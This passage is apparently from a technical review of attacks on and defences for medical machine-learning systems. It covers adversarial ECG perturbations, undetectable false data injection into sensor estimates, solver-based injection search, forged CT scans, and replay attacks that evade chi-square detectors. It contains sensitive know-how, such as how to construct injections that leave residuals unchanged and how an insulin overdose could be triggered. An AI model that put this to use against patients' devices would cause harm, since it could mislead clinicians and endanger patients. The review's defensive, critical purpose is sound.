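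About 90% of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of myocardial infarction (heart attack). Jia and Liao attribute this to a forged rise in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, which doctors also use to recognise infarction. This explanation is doubtful because heartbeats fall at different times in different recordings, so a fixed waveform can't coincide with every ST segment, and the preprint describes no step that aligns them. The preprint also reports that cardiologists found the altered traces plausible, but not how many took part or how often they agreed.

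If the forged rise would convince a cardiologist, the attack is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense, because the model's output would be reasonable for the false trace it was given. Training the model to be less sensitive to such rises could make it miss real infarctions.

### Control of only some sensors

An attacker may control just one of several devices that feed a model. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) tested such an attack in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*. Their model uses an ECG and motion sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle to recognise 12 activities, such as walking, cycling and lying down. They trained it on data from eight people and attacked it with data from two others.

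In this scenario, the attacker knows the model but can read and change only the ankle sensor. A second neural network, the generator, receives the ankle readings up to the present moment and outputs the change to add to them. The slow computation happens while the generator is trained, so the attack can run on live data. Training also requires chest and wrist readings, which the attacker doesn't have, so a third network, trained on other people's data, estimates them from the ankle readings.

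When the researchers trained the generator on the true values from all three devices, more than half the attacks succeeded even for the most difficult pair of activities, and every attempt to get arm raising classified as knee bending succeeded. With estimates learned from five people instead, the success rate fell, and with estimates from three it fell further. The attacker could still usually get arm raising classified as walking, but most attempts to get it classified as jogging failed.

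Using the ankle device probably helped the attack. A model using that device alone recognised 88% of standing and at least 93% of every other activity, performing more evenly than with the wrist or chest device alone. The researchers didn't test attacks through the wrist or chest devices, and two people are too few to show how much success varies between patients.

An attacker who controls only some of the sensors can also be exposed, because altered readings from one sensor may not fit those from the others. In the scenario of *ROAST* (2026), which covers glucose and heart monitoring, the attacker reads other data from the patient's phone to keep the false readings consistent with it. A false heart rate, for example, should still agree with the blood pressure.

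*Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on a simulated system that combines eight medical devices. The system turns vital signs such as heart rate, glucose and blood oxygen into 15 numbers and uses them to assign the patient to one of 11 states. The table shows how much the attacks reduced accuracy and how often they produced a state the attacker had chosen.

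| Attack | Model | Accuracy before | Loss of accuracy | Chosen state reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Decision tree | 90.2% | 32.3 points | 15.7% |
| HopSkipJump | Neural network | 85.1% | 24.1 points | 20.4% |
| Fast gradient method | Logistic regression | 88.1% | 3.0 points | 0.3% |
| Zeroth order optimisation | Random forest | 90.2% | 12.3 points | 8.2% |

Newaz and colleagues list HopSkipJump, the most damaging attack in the table, as a white-box attack. But it needs only the model's final decisions, so an outsider with query access could attempt it. The fast gradient method did little harm, perhaps partly because its target, a logistic regression model, is linear and has only 15 inputs. With so few inputs, by the calculation above, choosing the signs would multiply the effect of random noise by about 4 instead of 32. Each attack targeted a different model, so the table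 isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

When the attacker could alter values by at most 10%, neither HopSkipJump nor the fast gradient method ever reached a chosen state. All these results come from artificial patients, assembled from vital signs in separate public databases. A real patient's vital signs depend on one another, which could make false combinations either easier to spot or more effective.

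### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to carry out the attack during training and teach the model the correct answers. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* gives the objective as

minimise over θ: the average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

In this formula, θ stands for the model's weights and δ for a perturbation no larger than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which developers usually approximate with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training. Training takes a lot of computing time because every training step now contains an attack of many steps.

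Wiedeman and Wang tested adversarial training on two ECG collections, PhysioNet 2017 (one lead, four classes) and CPSC 2018 (12 leads, nine classes). They applied each defence to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. The table gives accuracy on clean recordings and under a white-box PGD attack on the whole ensemble. The values of ε aren't comparable between the two collections.

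| Ensemble | PhysioNet: clean | PhysioNet: ε = 10 | PhysioNet: ε = 50 | CPSC: clean | CPSC: ε = 0.025 | CPSC: ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 80.3% | 33.0% | 13.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 58.4% | 40.4% | 21.8% |
| Deliberately varied | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 24.4% | 8.8% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by half a point on PhysioNet and greatly improved accuracy under attack. On CPSC, it lowered clean accuracy by 22 points, and the model still misclassified most attacked recordings. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that their networks were too small to learn both the ordinary and the robust patterns in 12 leads.

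This drawback may be avoidable, however. *CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025), a second preprint, compares the F1 scores of several defences against the smooth attack of Han and colleagues on another 12-lead collection.

| Defence | Clean | Under smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
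| Denoiser (CardioDefense) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Separation of heartbeat and background (CPR) | 0.793 | 0.632 |

Adversarial training had the best score under attack and barely lowered the score on clean recordings, but the test was favourable because the model had trained on the same kind of attack. Han and colleagues had already warned that the method protects only against known attacks. In an extreme example from the *SCAR* preprint, a network trained only on the preprint's smooth, universal perturbations was right in just 3% of cases under PGD. Networks trained on PGD alone or on both attacks each resisted the universal perturbation in 90.2% of cases, and the one trained on both had a clean accuracy of 71.2%. The preprint also gives 90.2% as the share of successful attacks that ended in a diagnosis of infarction, so the figure needs checking.

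*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) applies the method more selectively, perturbing only the ECGs close to the model's decision boundary and training on these together with the originals. The study concerns children with congenital heart disease, for whom few recordings are available.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, even against the attack used in training. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which tests a model for a particle accelerator, explains that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might find a harmful perturbation that the first one missed. Adversarial training may also make it easier to work out whose records the developers used to train the model.

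### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee against small perturbations. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and gives the most frequent diagnosis. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't much change the share of copies that receive each diagnosis.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning diagnosis. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the certified radius, a result it credits to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, as

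R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, it converts 0.9 into 1.28. No perturbation smaller than R can change the diagnosis, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the diagnosis is correct, so a system can also certify a wrong one.

For long recordings, the radius can be too small to cover even slight changes to each sample. It limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which grows with the number of samples changed. Suppose σ is 0.1 millivolts and 90% of the noisy copies agree, so R is 0.128 millivolts. An attacker who changes 1,000 samples by 10 microvolts each, the limit that Han and colleagues used, produces a perturbation of √1,000 × 0.01 = 0.316 millivolts, well outside the radius. To cover it, p would have to be about 99.92%. Even if every noisy copy received the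 same diagnosis, the system would need about 8,800 copies to establish that p is this high with a one-in-1,000 chance of error.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. A hospital could wait for the result of a routine ECG, but a monitor that has to raise an alarm within seconds leaves less time for computation. More noise enlarges the certified radius only if the model's predictions on the noisy copies still agree, and strong noise hides the small P wave that some diagnoses depend on.

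In the *CPR* comparison, smoothing raised the F1 score under attack from 0.532 to 0.632 without measurably reducing performance on clean recordings. Jia and Liao write that their own method matches smoothing's "certified robustness", but the table contains no certified radii. It shows only that the two methods did equally well against one attack, and their method offers no comparable guarantee against that attack.

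### Varied ensembles

An ensemble should be harder to mislead than a single network, provided its members have different weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang encouraged such differences by penalising networks during training when one network's internal features were predictable from another's, and by giving different networks different frequency bands of the ECG. The penalty added about 10 minutes to roughly six hours of training per network, and the split into frequency bands added no noticeable time.

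This variety helped the ensemble recognise doubtful cases but, as the table above shows, didn't make its diagnoses more robust. At ε = 50 on PhysioNet, its accuracy was 5.6%, hardly better than the standard ensemble's 2.8%. When the networks disagree, the system can mark the result as uncertain and refer the recording to a doctor. Averaged over all possible cut-offs for uncertainty, the varied ensemble marked 68% of its wrong answers as uncertain under this attack, compared with 16% for the standard one.

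The defence didn't lower clean accuracy on either collection, but it could create extra work. On clean CPSC recordings, the share of results that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain fell from 77.9% to 71.5%. An attacker could also cause disagreement to overload staff with referrals.

Wiedeman and Wang simulated such referrals with a mixture of clean and attacked recordings, assuming that doctors would classify every referred case correctly. The varied ensemble left the fewest errors on CPSC. However, the networks in an ensemble may not disagree about an attacked recording. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that leads all of them confidently to the same wrong diagnosis, which is a harder test than an attack that only changes the diagnosis.

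### Cleaning the input with generative models

A generative model learns what genuine recordings look like and can produce new ones that resemble them. Developers can use it to reconstruct each incoming recording before the classifier receives it, hoping to keep the heartbeat and remove the perturbation. They don't have to retrain the classifier, and clean recordings should pass through almost unchanged.

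Many such defences looked strong because the cleaning step blocked the attacker's gradient. PGD fails if the step involves rounding or random choices, but a harmful perturbation may still exist. Wiedeman and Wang note that defences relying on this effect stopped only weak attackers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several of them, including some that cleaned images with generative models.

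The attacks used two techniques. The first runs the real cleaning step forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A good cleaner changes the input very little, so the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the cleaner did nothing. The second averages the gradient over many runs to account for random choices.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) applied both techniques to its own defence, an image anomaly detector that uses random sampling. In most tests, the area under the ROC curve was 5 to 10 points lower than under ordinary PGD. The defence, which doesn't use generative cleaning, still held up reasonably well, but the difference shows how much testing with a standard attack can overstate robustness.

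Cleaning can fail on ECGs even without an adaptive attacker. In the *CPR* comparison, the F1 score under the smooth attack was 0.384 with the CardioDefense denoiser and 0.532 with no defence. Jia and Liao explain that the denoiser preserves smooth perturbations because they resemble real waves. That would explain why the denoiser didn't help, but not why it lowered the score.

Their own method trains a network to reconstruct the ECG from two separate sets of features, one for the P, QRS and T waves and one for the background. The classifier is meant to rely on the first set. The method lowered F1 on clean data by 0.003 and performed as well as randomised smoothing under attack, while needing only a single run of the model. On a dataset the model hadn't trained on, its advantage under attack was smaller, with an F1 of 0.437 compared with 0.392 for no defence.

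The preprint also proves that the method ignores certain perturbations, but the proof uses a linear approximation of the network and covers only changes that lie entirely outside the heartbeat's waves. An attacker can change the waves themselves, as Han and colleagues did.

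## False data injection into sensor readings

False data injection means replacing or shifting sensor readings so that the system receiving them acts on false information. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which has to be small, an injected reading can be far from the true value as long as it is consistent with the rest of the system's data. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) gives the best-known result on such attacks, a way for an attacker to make false readings perfectly consistent with that data.

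### An injection that leaves no trace

A grid's control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the network from meter readings. The journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), uses the linear model

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the list of n unknown quantities, and e the measurement errors. H is a matrix in which each row shows how one reading depends on the unknowns. There are usually more readings than unknowns, and because of the errors they don't fit together exactly. The control centre therefore chooses the estimate x̂ that fits them best:

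x̂ = Kz, with K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

W gives more weight to the more precise meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. A broken meter usually makes the residual large, so the system treats the readings as faulty when its length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by an error c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The definition of K gives KH = I, the identity matrix, so

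new estimate = K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual hasn't changed. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however strict the threshold. The attacker doesn't need to know the current readings, because a depends only on H and c.

Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an undetectable attack, whichever meters they are. Far fewer can be enough if they are the right ones, because each quantity in a grid affects only some of the meters. In a simulated network with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

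### Three measurements of one heart rate

An intensive care patient may have three sensors that measure heart rate. One is the ECG. Another is an optical pulse sensor on the finger, which detects changes in blood volume from the light that passes through the skin. The third is an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery, which measures the pressure wave of each beat. The three readings all measure one unknown, so H is a column of three ones. If the sensors are equally precise, the least-squares estimate is the average of the three readings.

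The table shows what happens when the true rate is 80 beats per minute and an attacker adds 30 to one or more of the readings.

| Sensors altered | ECG | Pulse sensor | Arterial line | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One | 110 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 20, −10, −10 |
| Two | 110 | 110 | 80 | 100 | 10, 10, −20 |
| Three | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0, 0, 0 |

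One false reading moves the estimate by only 10, and the residuals show which sensor disagrees, whereas three false readings move it by the full 30 and the residuals don't reveal the attack. The second case matches the general result because the attacker controls more than m − n = 2 sensors.

Two false readings are in some ways the worst case. The check raises an alarm, but the accurate sensor has the largest residual. Some older grid systems removed the reading with the largest residual and then recalculated the estimate. Here, that would discard the arterial line and leave the two false readings of 110.

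An attacker who controls one sensor can still exploit the check's tolerance for ordinary measurement errors. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 2 beats per minute, and the threshold is set so that 1% of genuine readings cause a false alarm. If the other two readings are exact, the attacker can add about 7 beats per minute to the third without exceeding the threshold. This moves the estimate by about 2.5 beats per minute, which is harmless for a heart rate. But optical pulse sensors are less reliable than this in practice. Batista and colleagues list the measurement procedure, the surroundings and skin pigmentation among the factors that affect their accuracy. A check that tolerates larger errors also lets an attacker shift the estimate further.

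Redundant sensors therefore help only if the attacker can't reach enough of them. Three sensors connected to the same bedside monitor may send their readings over one network cable, so an attacker who controls the cable controls all three. A patient with a single glucose sensor has no redundancy, so the estimate equals the reading and the residual is always zero. To detect a false value, the system has to compare the reading with something else, such as a prediction from earlier readings, meals and insulin doses.

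The proof also assumes that the system is linear and that the attacker knows H. In a power grid, H changes whenever engineers take equipment out of service, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate in large networks, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. Liu and colleagues mention all these obstacles and don't claim that the attack would be easy.

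Medicine differs on each point. Anyone can write down H for the three heart rate sensors. The relationship between glucose and insulin isn't linear and varies between patients and from day to day, so an attacker can't calculate a perfectly undetectable injection. But the defender doesn't know it exactly either, so they have to accept a wide range of readings as possible.

### Four patterns and two aims

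Researchers usually study injection into body signals using a few standard patterns. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) defines four of them. In the table, x is the true reading, x′ is the false one, and t is when the attack begins. The last three patterns continue for d readings, indexed by k from 0 to d − 1.

| Pattern | False reading |
|---|---|
| Single spike | x′(t) = x(t) + η |
| Stuck value | x′(t + k) = v |
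| Slow drift | x′(t + k) = x(t + k) + δ × k/(d − 1) |
| Constant offset | x′(t + k) = x(t + k) + β |

A spike changes one reading by a random amount η. A stuck value replaces every reading with the same number v, so the natural variation disappears. An offset keeps that variation but moves the whole signal by β, as a badly calibrated sensor would.

Drift reaches its full error δ only at the end, which makes it hard to catch with a limit on sudden changes. If a patient's glucose stays at 75 mg/dL and an attacker wants the system to read 195, an offset produces a jump of 120 mg/dL between two readings. A drift over 21 readings, taken five minutes apart, adds only 6 mg/dL at each step and reaches 195 in 100 minutes, which looks much like the rise after a meal.

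Hasan and colleagues distinguish two aims. A covert attack hides a real emergency by keeping the readings within the alarm limits, for example by reporting a constant 75 beats per minute while the heart is racing. A disruptive attack produces false alarms so that staff stop trusting the monitor. A single spike may be enough for one false alarm, but hiding an emergency requires false readings for as long as the emergency lasts. In an automated system, an attacker may also aim to trigger a harmful treatment.

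The four patterns are convenient for experiments, but they imitate an attacker only in a limited way. According to Hasan and colleagues, no public collection of body signals contains real injection attacks, so researchers have to add artificial ones to genuine recordings. Their own procedure starts an attack with a probability of 5% at each time step and chooses the sensor, pattern and size at random. It doesn't look for the moment or the value that would do the most harm. As printed, the drifts and offsets are always positive, so none of them hides a high heart rate by lowering the readings.

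The procedure alters only one sensor at a time. This matches the second row of the table in the heart rate example, where the other sensors contradict the false reading. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could change several signals together so that each looks plausible, and leave this case for future work.

### Injection against a learned model

Many medical systems classify a patient's condition with a learned model and use a second model to check whether the readings belong together. There is then no simple formula like a = Hc. The attacker has to find changes Δ to the readings x that meet several conditions at once:

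- The classifier assigns x + Δ to the condition the attacker wants.
- The consistency check accepts x + Δ.
- Δ changes no more than M sensors, the number the attacker can reach.
- No reading changes by more than a fraction A of its true value.

The first condition requires the false readings to cross the classifier's decision boundary, which separates one diagnosis from another. The second condition limits where they can cross it. The classifier may accept a combination of readings as high blood pressure even though no real patient with high blood pressure would have it, and a good check will reject that combination.

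If the attacker meets both conditions well, the false readings are believable but don't describe the patient being monitored. The classifier's output may then be reasonable for the readings it receives, as with a forged sign of infarction that would convince a cardiologist, and adversarial training can't correct it.

In *Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems*, Haque, Rahman and Uluagac present SHChecker, a tool that searches for such injections. It is meant for designers, who know the details of both models, and it searches by solving a logical problem instead of following a gradient.

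A decision tree is easy to translate into logic because each path through it is a list of comparisons. One path in the published example leads to a diagnosis if four readings fall on the required sides of their thresholds, which are 20.5, 8.5, 94.005 and 140.46. Logistic regression and neural networks contain curved functions, which SHChecker replaces with linear approximations.

The consistency check groups similar readings from past patients into clusters. For every diagnosis and every pair of sensors, SHChecker draws polygons around these clusters. To test a new pair of readings, it plots the pair as a point, draws a horizontal line from the point to the right, and counts how many of a polygon's edges the line crosses. An odd number means the point is inside the polygon. With eight sensors there are 28 pairs, and the check accepts the readings only if every pair lies inside one of its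 polygons.

SHChecker passes these conditions to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all of them or establishes that none exist. If there is no solution, SHChecker can assume the attacker controls more sensors and try again. This shows how many sensors an attacker would need for a particular goal, much as m − n does for a linear system.

In one case study on artificial data, the goal was to make a patient with high cholesterol look like one with high blood pressure.

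| | Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Diastolic pressure | Blood oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 122.94 | 75.98 | 153.56 | 93.2 |
| Injection that passes the classifier alone | 122.94 | 73.46 | 153.56 | 98.5 |
| Injection that also passes the consistency check | 120.33 | 81.86 | 149.67 | 98.5 |

The check made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The attacker had to change all four readings instead of two, though none by more than 8%.

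In every row of the example, however, systolic pressure (the peak during each heartbeat) is lower than diastolic pressure (the low point between beats). That is impossible, so a doctor would reject them all. The two columns may have been swapped. The published tree also never seems to test the value labelled systolic. If the sensors are numbered in the order used in the paper's charts, the attacker could have deceived the classifier by altering one sensor instead of two, raising blood oxygen above 94.005.

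Other goals required altering readings from two to four of the eight sensors in the artificial data. Haque and colleagues also analysed 26 measurements from patients under anaesthesia, where an attacker had to alter more than 20 to make a normal patient appear short of oxygen. For another patient, changing eight measurements by 2.1 to 9.9% was enough to replace one set of alarms with another. One can therefore infer little about security from the number of sensors without also specifying the attacker's goal.

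A result of "no attack found" is less conclusive for neural networks than for decision trees. The logical version of a decision tree behaves exactly like the original, but approximating the neural network in the anaesthesia study reduced its F1 score from 0.98 to 0.89, so the solver was examining a noticeably different model. Haque and colleagues found fewer attacks against neural networks than against decision trees and recommend neural networks as more robust. But they acknowledge that the approximation can cause SHChecker to miss attacks, which might explain part of the difference.

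Checking sensors in pairs can miss false readings, because three readings may look normal in every pair but be impossible together. An attack that passes the pairwise check might therefore fail against a model that considers all the readings at once. The researchers tested this, but their results are hard to interpret. The table lists the share of successful attacks as 97.1 to 100%, but they write in the text that the models recognised the false readings as attacks.

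SHChecker also examines each set of readings separately and can't analyse detectors that follow a signal over time. With 30 measurements, the solver took a little over five minutes, and preparing the conditions took hours. A designer can wait that long, but an attacker would have to choose a patient whose readings stay fairly steady while the solver runs.

### Demonstrations on medical systems

All these calculations assume that the attacker can change the readings, and several experiments show that this is realistic. McKee (2018), in *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds*, falsified the vital signs that a bedside monitor sends to a central station, where nurses watch many patients at once. The station accepted the false heart rate because nothing in the data proved which device had sent it. Message authentication would have let the station reject it. The attack didn't alter the screen beside the bed,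 so a nurse who went to the patient could have seen the true values.

Haque and colleagues cite two further examples. In one, Pournaghshband and colleagues intercepted the connection between a Bluetooth pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen and pulse, and the device receiving its data. In the other, researchers played specially prepared music near the pressure sensors of a hospital isolation room, which is kept at low air pressure so that germs can't escape. The music made the sensors give wrong readings, which could have caused the ventilation system to let contaminated air out, even though nobody had tampered with its software or network.

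Medical images are as open to injection as single readings. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) added fake lung tumours to CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, and removed real tumours. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images while another tries to distinguish them from genuine ones. Three radiologists who didn't know about the attack diagnosed cancer in nearly all the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in nearly all the scans with tumours removed. Even after being told about the attack, they misjudged more than half of the altered scans. The attack also deceived an automated screening program.

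A radiologist can correct a program that misreads a genuine scan, but has little chance of catching the error if the scan itself is false. This makes the CT experiment important, because people often assume that a doctor will catch a computer's mistakes. To test access to the data, the researchers also connected a small device to a hospital's internal network, with the hospital's permission, and intercepted scans.

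Elnawawy and colleagues altered the glucose readings sent to a published prediction model so that it would predict high levels for patients whose glucose was normal or low. In an invented example, a patient's target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the patient's true glucose is 75 but the system receives a reading of 190, it calculates a dose of (190 − 110)/40 = 2 units. That dose would lower glucose by 80 mg/dL, more than the patient's entire 75, so the patient would be in serious danger long before the insulin had its full effect.

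In a closed loop, the attacker would also have to keep up the deception after the first dose. The true glucose level would begin to fall, and a single genuine reading could reveal that something was wrong. A constant reading of 190 might also look suspicious, because the insulin should have lowered it. The most convincing false signal would fall as the system predicts, so the attacker would need a reasonably good model of the patient.

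The number of products exposed in this way is much less certain. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, judged 11 of 15 FDA-authorised devices to be susceptible to false data injection. They compared public documents with known weaknesses in connected equipment, without attacking the devices themselves, and had to guess the learning method used in many of them.

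The same paper cites a study of problems reported to the FDA for devices that use machine learning. More than 80% of the reports concerned data acquisition, where the device received wrong data or none at all. The paper doesn't attribute these problems to attackers, but they show that such devices already receive bad input without an attack.

### Finding injection routes before a device is sold

To prevent injection, a manufacturer first has to know where false data could enter, including through other companies' equipment. Hallajiyan and colleagues developed SAMD to automate part of this search and tried it on five FDA-cleared products. These products recommend insulin doses (d-Nav), measure bone density from CT scans (ABMD), detect diabetic eye disease (IDx-DR), assess embryos (KIDScore D3), and measure pulse and breathing by camera (Oxehealth Vital Signs).

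SAMD starts with a diagram of the device, the equipment connected to it and the data that flow between them. It then searches the device's documents for technologies such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system. For each technology, it retrieves up to 10 of the most recent entries from a public database of security flaws, and a language model, GPT-4o, decides whether each flaw could allow someone to insert or change data. GPT-4o then describes how an attacker might use each relevant flaw, from gathering information to the effect on the patient.

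SAMD's first step found all 30 technologies named in the documents, but it may have missed others in the devices because manufacturers keep many technical details confidential. In the second step, it retrieved 165 flaws and selected 57 as relevant. The researchers checked the 57 by hand and agreed that 36 were relevant, a precision of 63.2%.

| Device | Flaws selected by SAMD | Confirmed by the researchers | Attack scenarios judged correct |
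|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | 17 | 8 | 100% |

Precision varied by product. Fewer than half of the flaws the tool selected for the insulin and camera products were relevant, compared with about three quarters for the bone density and eye disease products. Some wrong suggestions are tolerable because an expert can discard them, but a missed flaw is more serious.

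To look for missed flaws, the researchers checked 22 of the 108 entries that SAMD had rejected. They found none that were relevant and reported 100% recall (sensitivity) in the sample. The sample is too small to show that recall was that high overall. If 12 of the 108 rejected entries had been relevant, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none among 22, and SAMD would have found only 36 of 48 relevant flaws, or 75%. SAMD also considered only the 10 most recent flaws for each technology.

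The reported 95.3% accuracy of the attack scenarios needs even more caution. Two other language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the scenarios, and a scenario counted as correct only if both models approved every step. Despite this strict rule, the models checked only whether the description fitted the device and the flaw. They didn't test whether the attack would work. People evaluated the scenarios for only five flaws, one per device, when choosing which language model to use.

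The 95.3% figure is also an average over the five devices, so the single scenario for the embryo product counts as much as the 17 for the eye disease product. If every scenario counts equally, the approval rate is 89% (32 of 36). All 36 were based on flaws that the researchers had already confirmed. Without the researchers' check, SAMD would also have written scenarios for the 21 irrelevant flaws.

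SAMD's main advantage is speed. For the eye disease product, it took about three minutes, while Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person would need five and a half hours. They recommend that an expert review the output before anyone relies on it, which would take up some of the time saved.

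## Replay of old recordings

A replay attack presents genuine data from the past as if they were current. With false data injection, the attacker has to invent readings that fit together. With replay, the patient's body has already produced them. If x(t) is the true reading at time t and d is the age of the recording, the system receives

x′(t) = x(t − d)

Every replayed value was correct when it was recorded and is wrong only in its timing, so a check for impossible values accepts it. A detector trained on the patient's normal readings will usually accept it too, and may even have been trained on the same data. If the attacker recorded several sensors at once, their readings also agree with one another.

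*Hybrid VAE-Transformer-based multi-task learning*, a 2026 paper on electric vehicle chargers, argues that a model limited to a short window of recent readings won't notice a replay, whereas one that compares longer stretches can. A longer window helps if the recording doesn't fit the readings before it, but it helps less when the patient was in much the same state, such as asleep, during both the recording and the replay.

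Artificial test data can make replay look easier to detect than it is. *CNN-BiLSTM-Based Hybrid Deep Learning for Multi-Metric Anomaly Detection and Mitigation* (2026) simulated replay on a glucose sensor by duplicating parts of its log, raising the recorded duplication rate and changing a field called "replay_flag". A detector that learns from such fields can detect the simulated replay without recognising an old recording.

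### What attackers can replay

A model that monitors a patient's heart raises no alarm if it receives a healthy trace recorded the day before while the patient's heart is failing. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and looped them during its attacks. Replay can also trigger harmful treatment. An old high glucose reading, replayed when the patient's glucose is normal, may lead to an unnecessary insulin dose. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) lists replay among the attacks that earlier researchers demonstrated on glucose monitors.

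An attacker can also replay a command, such as an instruction to a pump to deliver insulin, and so bypass the model that calculates the dose. Biometric models, which identify people by physical traits such as voice or heartbeat, are a third target because an attacker can replay a recording of the trait.

None of these attacks requires knowledge of the model, but the attacker does need a suitable recording. Cai and Venkatasubramanian exclude replay from their study of wearable sensors because they assume that the attacker cannot access the patient's past medical records. This assumption is too optimistic if the attacker can listen to the radio link, since they can then make a recording without the hospital's files. Encryption makes it harder to choose a useful recording, but an attacker may guess, for instance, that readings sent at night are unremarkable.

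### Why the residuals look normal

A system that controls something can compare each reading with the one it expected. Mo and Sinopoli showed in 2009 why this comparison often fails to reveal a replay, and extended the analysis with Chabukswar in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014). Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey, describe the system with two equations:

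x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k)

Here x is the true state at step k, u the control input, and y the sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state develops, how the input affects it, and how the sensors measure it. The random disturbances w and v affect the state and the measurements, respectively.

A Kalman filter, a standard method of estimation, predicts the state as x̂(k) before the reading arrives, then uses the reading to correct the prediction. The residual is r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k). The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals over the last T steps, scaled by their usual covariance P:

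g(k) = sum over the last T steps of rᵀP⁻¹r

For a single sensor, g is the sum of the squared residuals divided by their variance. With m sensors, g averages mT in normal operation. The system raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold η, which the designer chooses to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Let K be the filter's gain, which determines how strongly a reading corrects the prediction, and L the controller's gain, which turns the corrected estimate into a control input. The next prediction is then

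x̂(k+1) = (A + BL)(I − KC)x̂(k) + (A + BL)Ky(k)

The system followed the same rule when the attacker made the recording, and it is now receiving the same readings y again. The last term is therefore the same both times. If D is the difference between the current prediction and the one made at the time of the recording, then

D(k+1) = F × D(k), with F = (A + BL)(I − KC)

F is stable when all its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, so repeated multiplication by F shrinks any difference to zero. The predictions and residuals then converge to the old ones, and the chi-square test raises alarms no more often than its false-alarm rate. If F is unstable, the difference normally grows at each step, and the probability of detection approaches 1.

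In a hypothetical system with one sensor, where A, B and C are all 1, K is 0.5 and L is −0.5, F is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the current prediction is 10 units away from the old one when the replay begins, the difference falls to 2.5 after one step and to about 0.04 after four. The test may raise an alarm in the first few steps, but after that it won't detect the replay.

The controller helps hide the replay because it responds to the old readings with the commands it gave when they were recorded, and the filter then predicts the old results. Designers normally choose the gains K and L for good control, so changing them to make F unstable would worsen control.

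The analysis assumes a linear system in a steady state. The abstract of a talk on the work at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares the attacker to intruders who replay old security camera footage and need to know only that nothing much is supposed to happen. A patient's day is less uniform. If an app has a record that the patient has just eaten lunch, it predicts a rise in glucose that a replay of last night's readings won't show. During the night, there may be no such event to reveal the replay.

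As with injection, a single genuine reading can expose a replay attack. In an experiment by Bird and colleagues, which injected false glucose values instead of replaying old ones, the attack occasionally lapsed and let true readings through, producing a visible drop each time.

### A random signal in the control input

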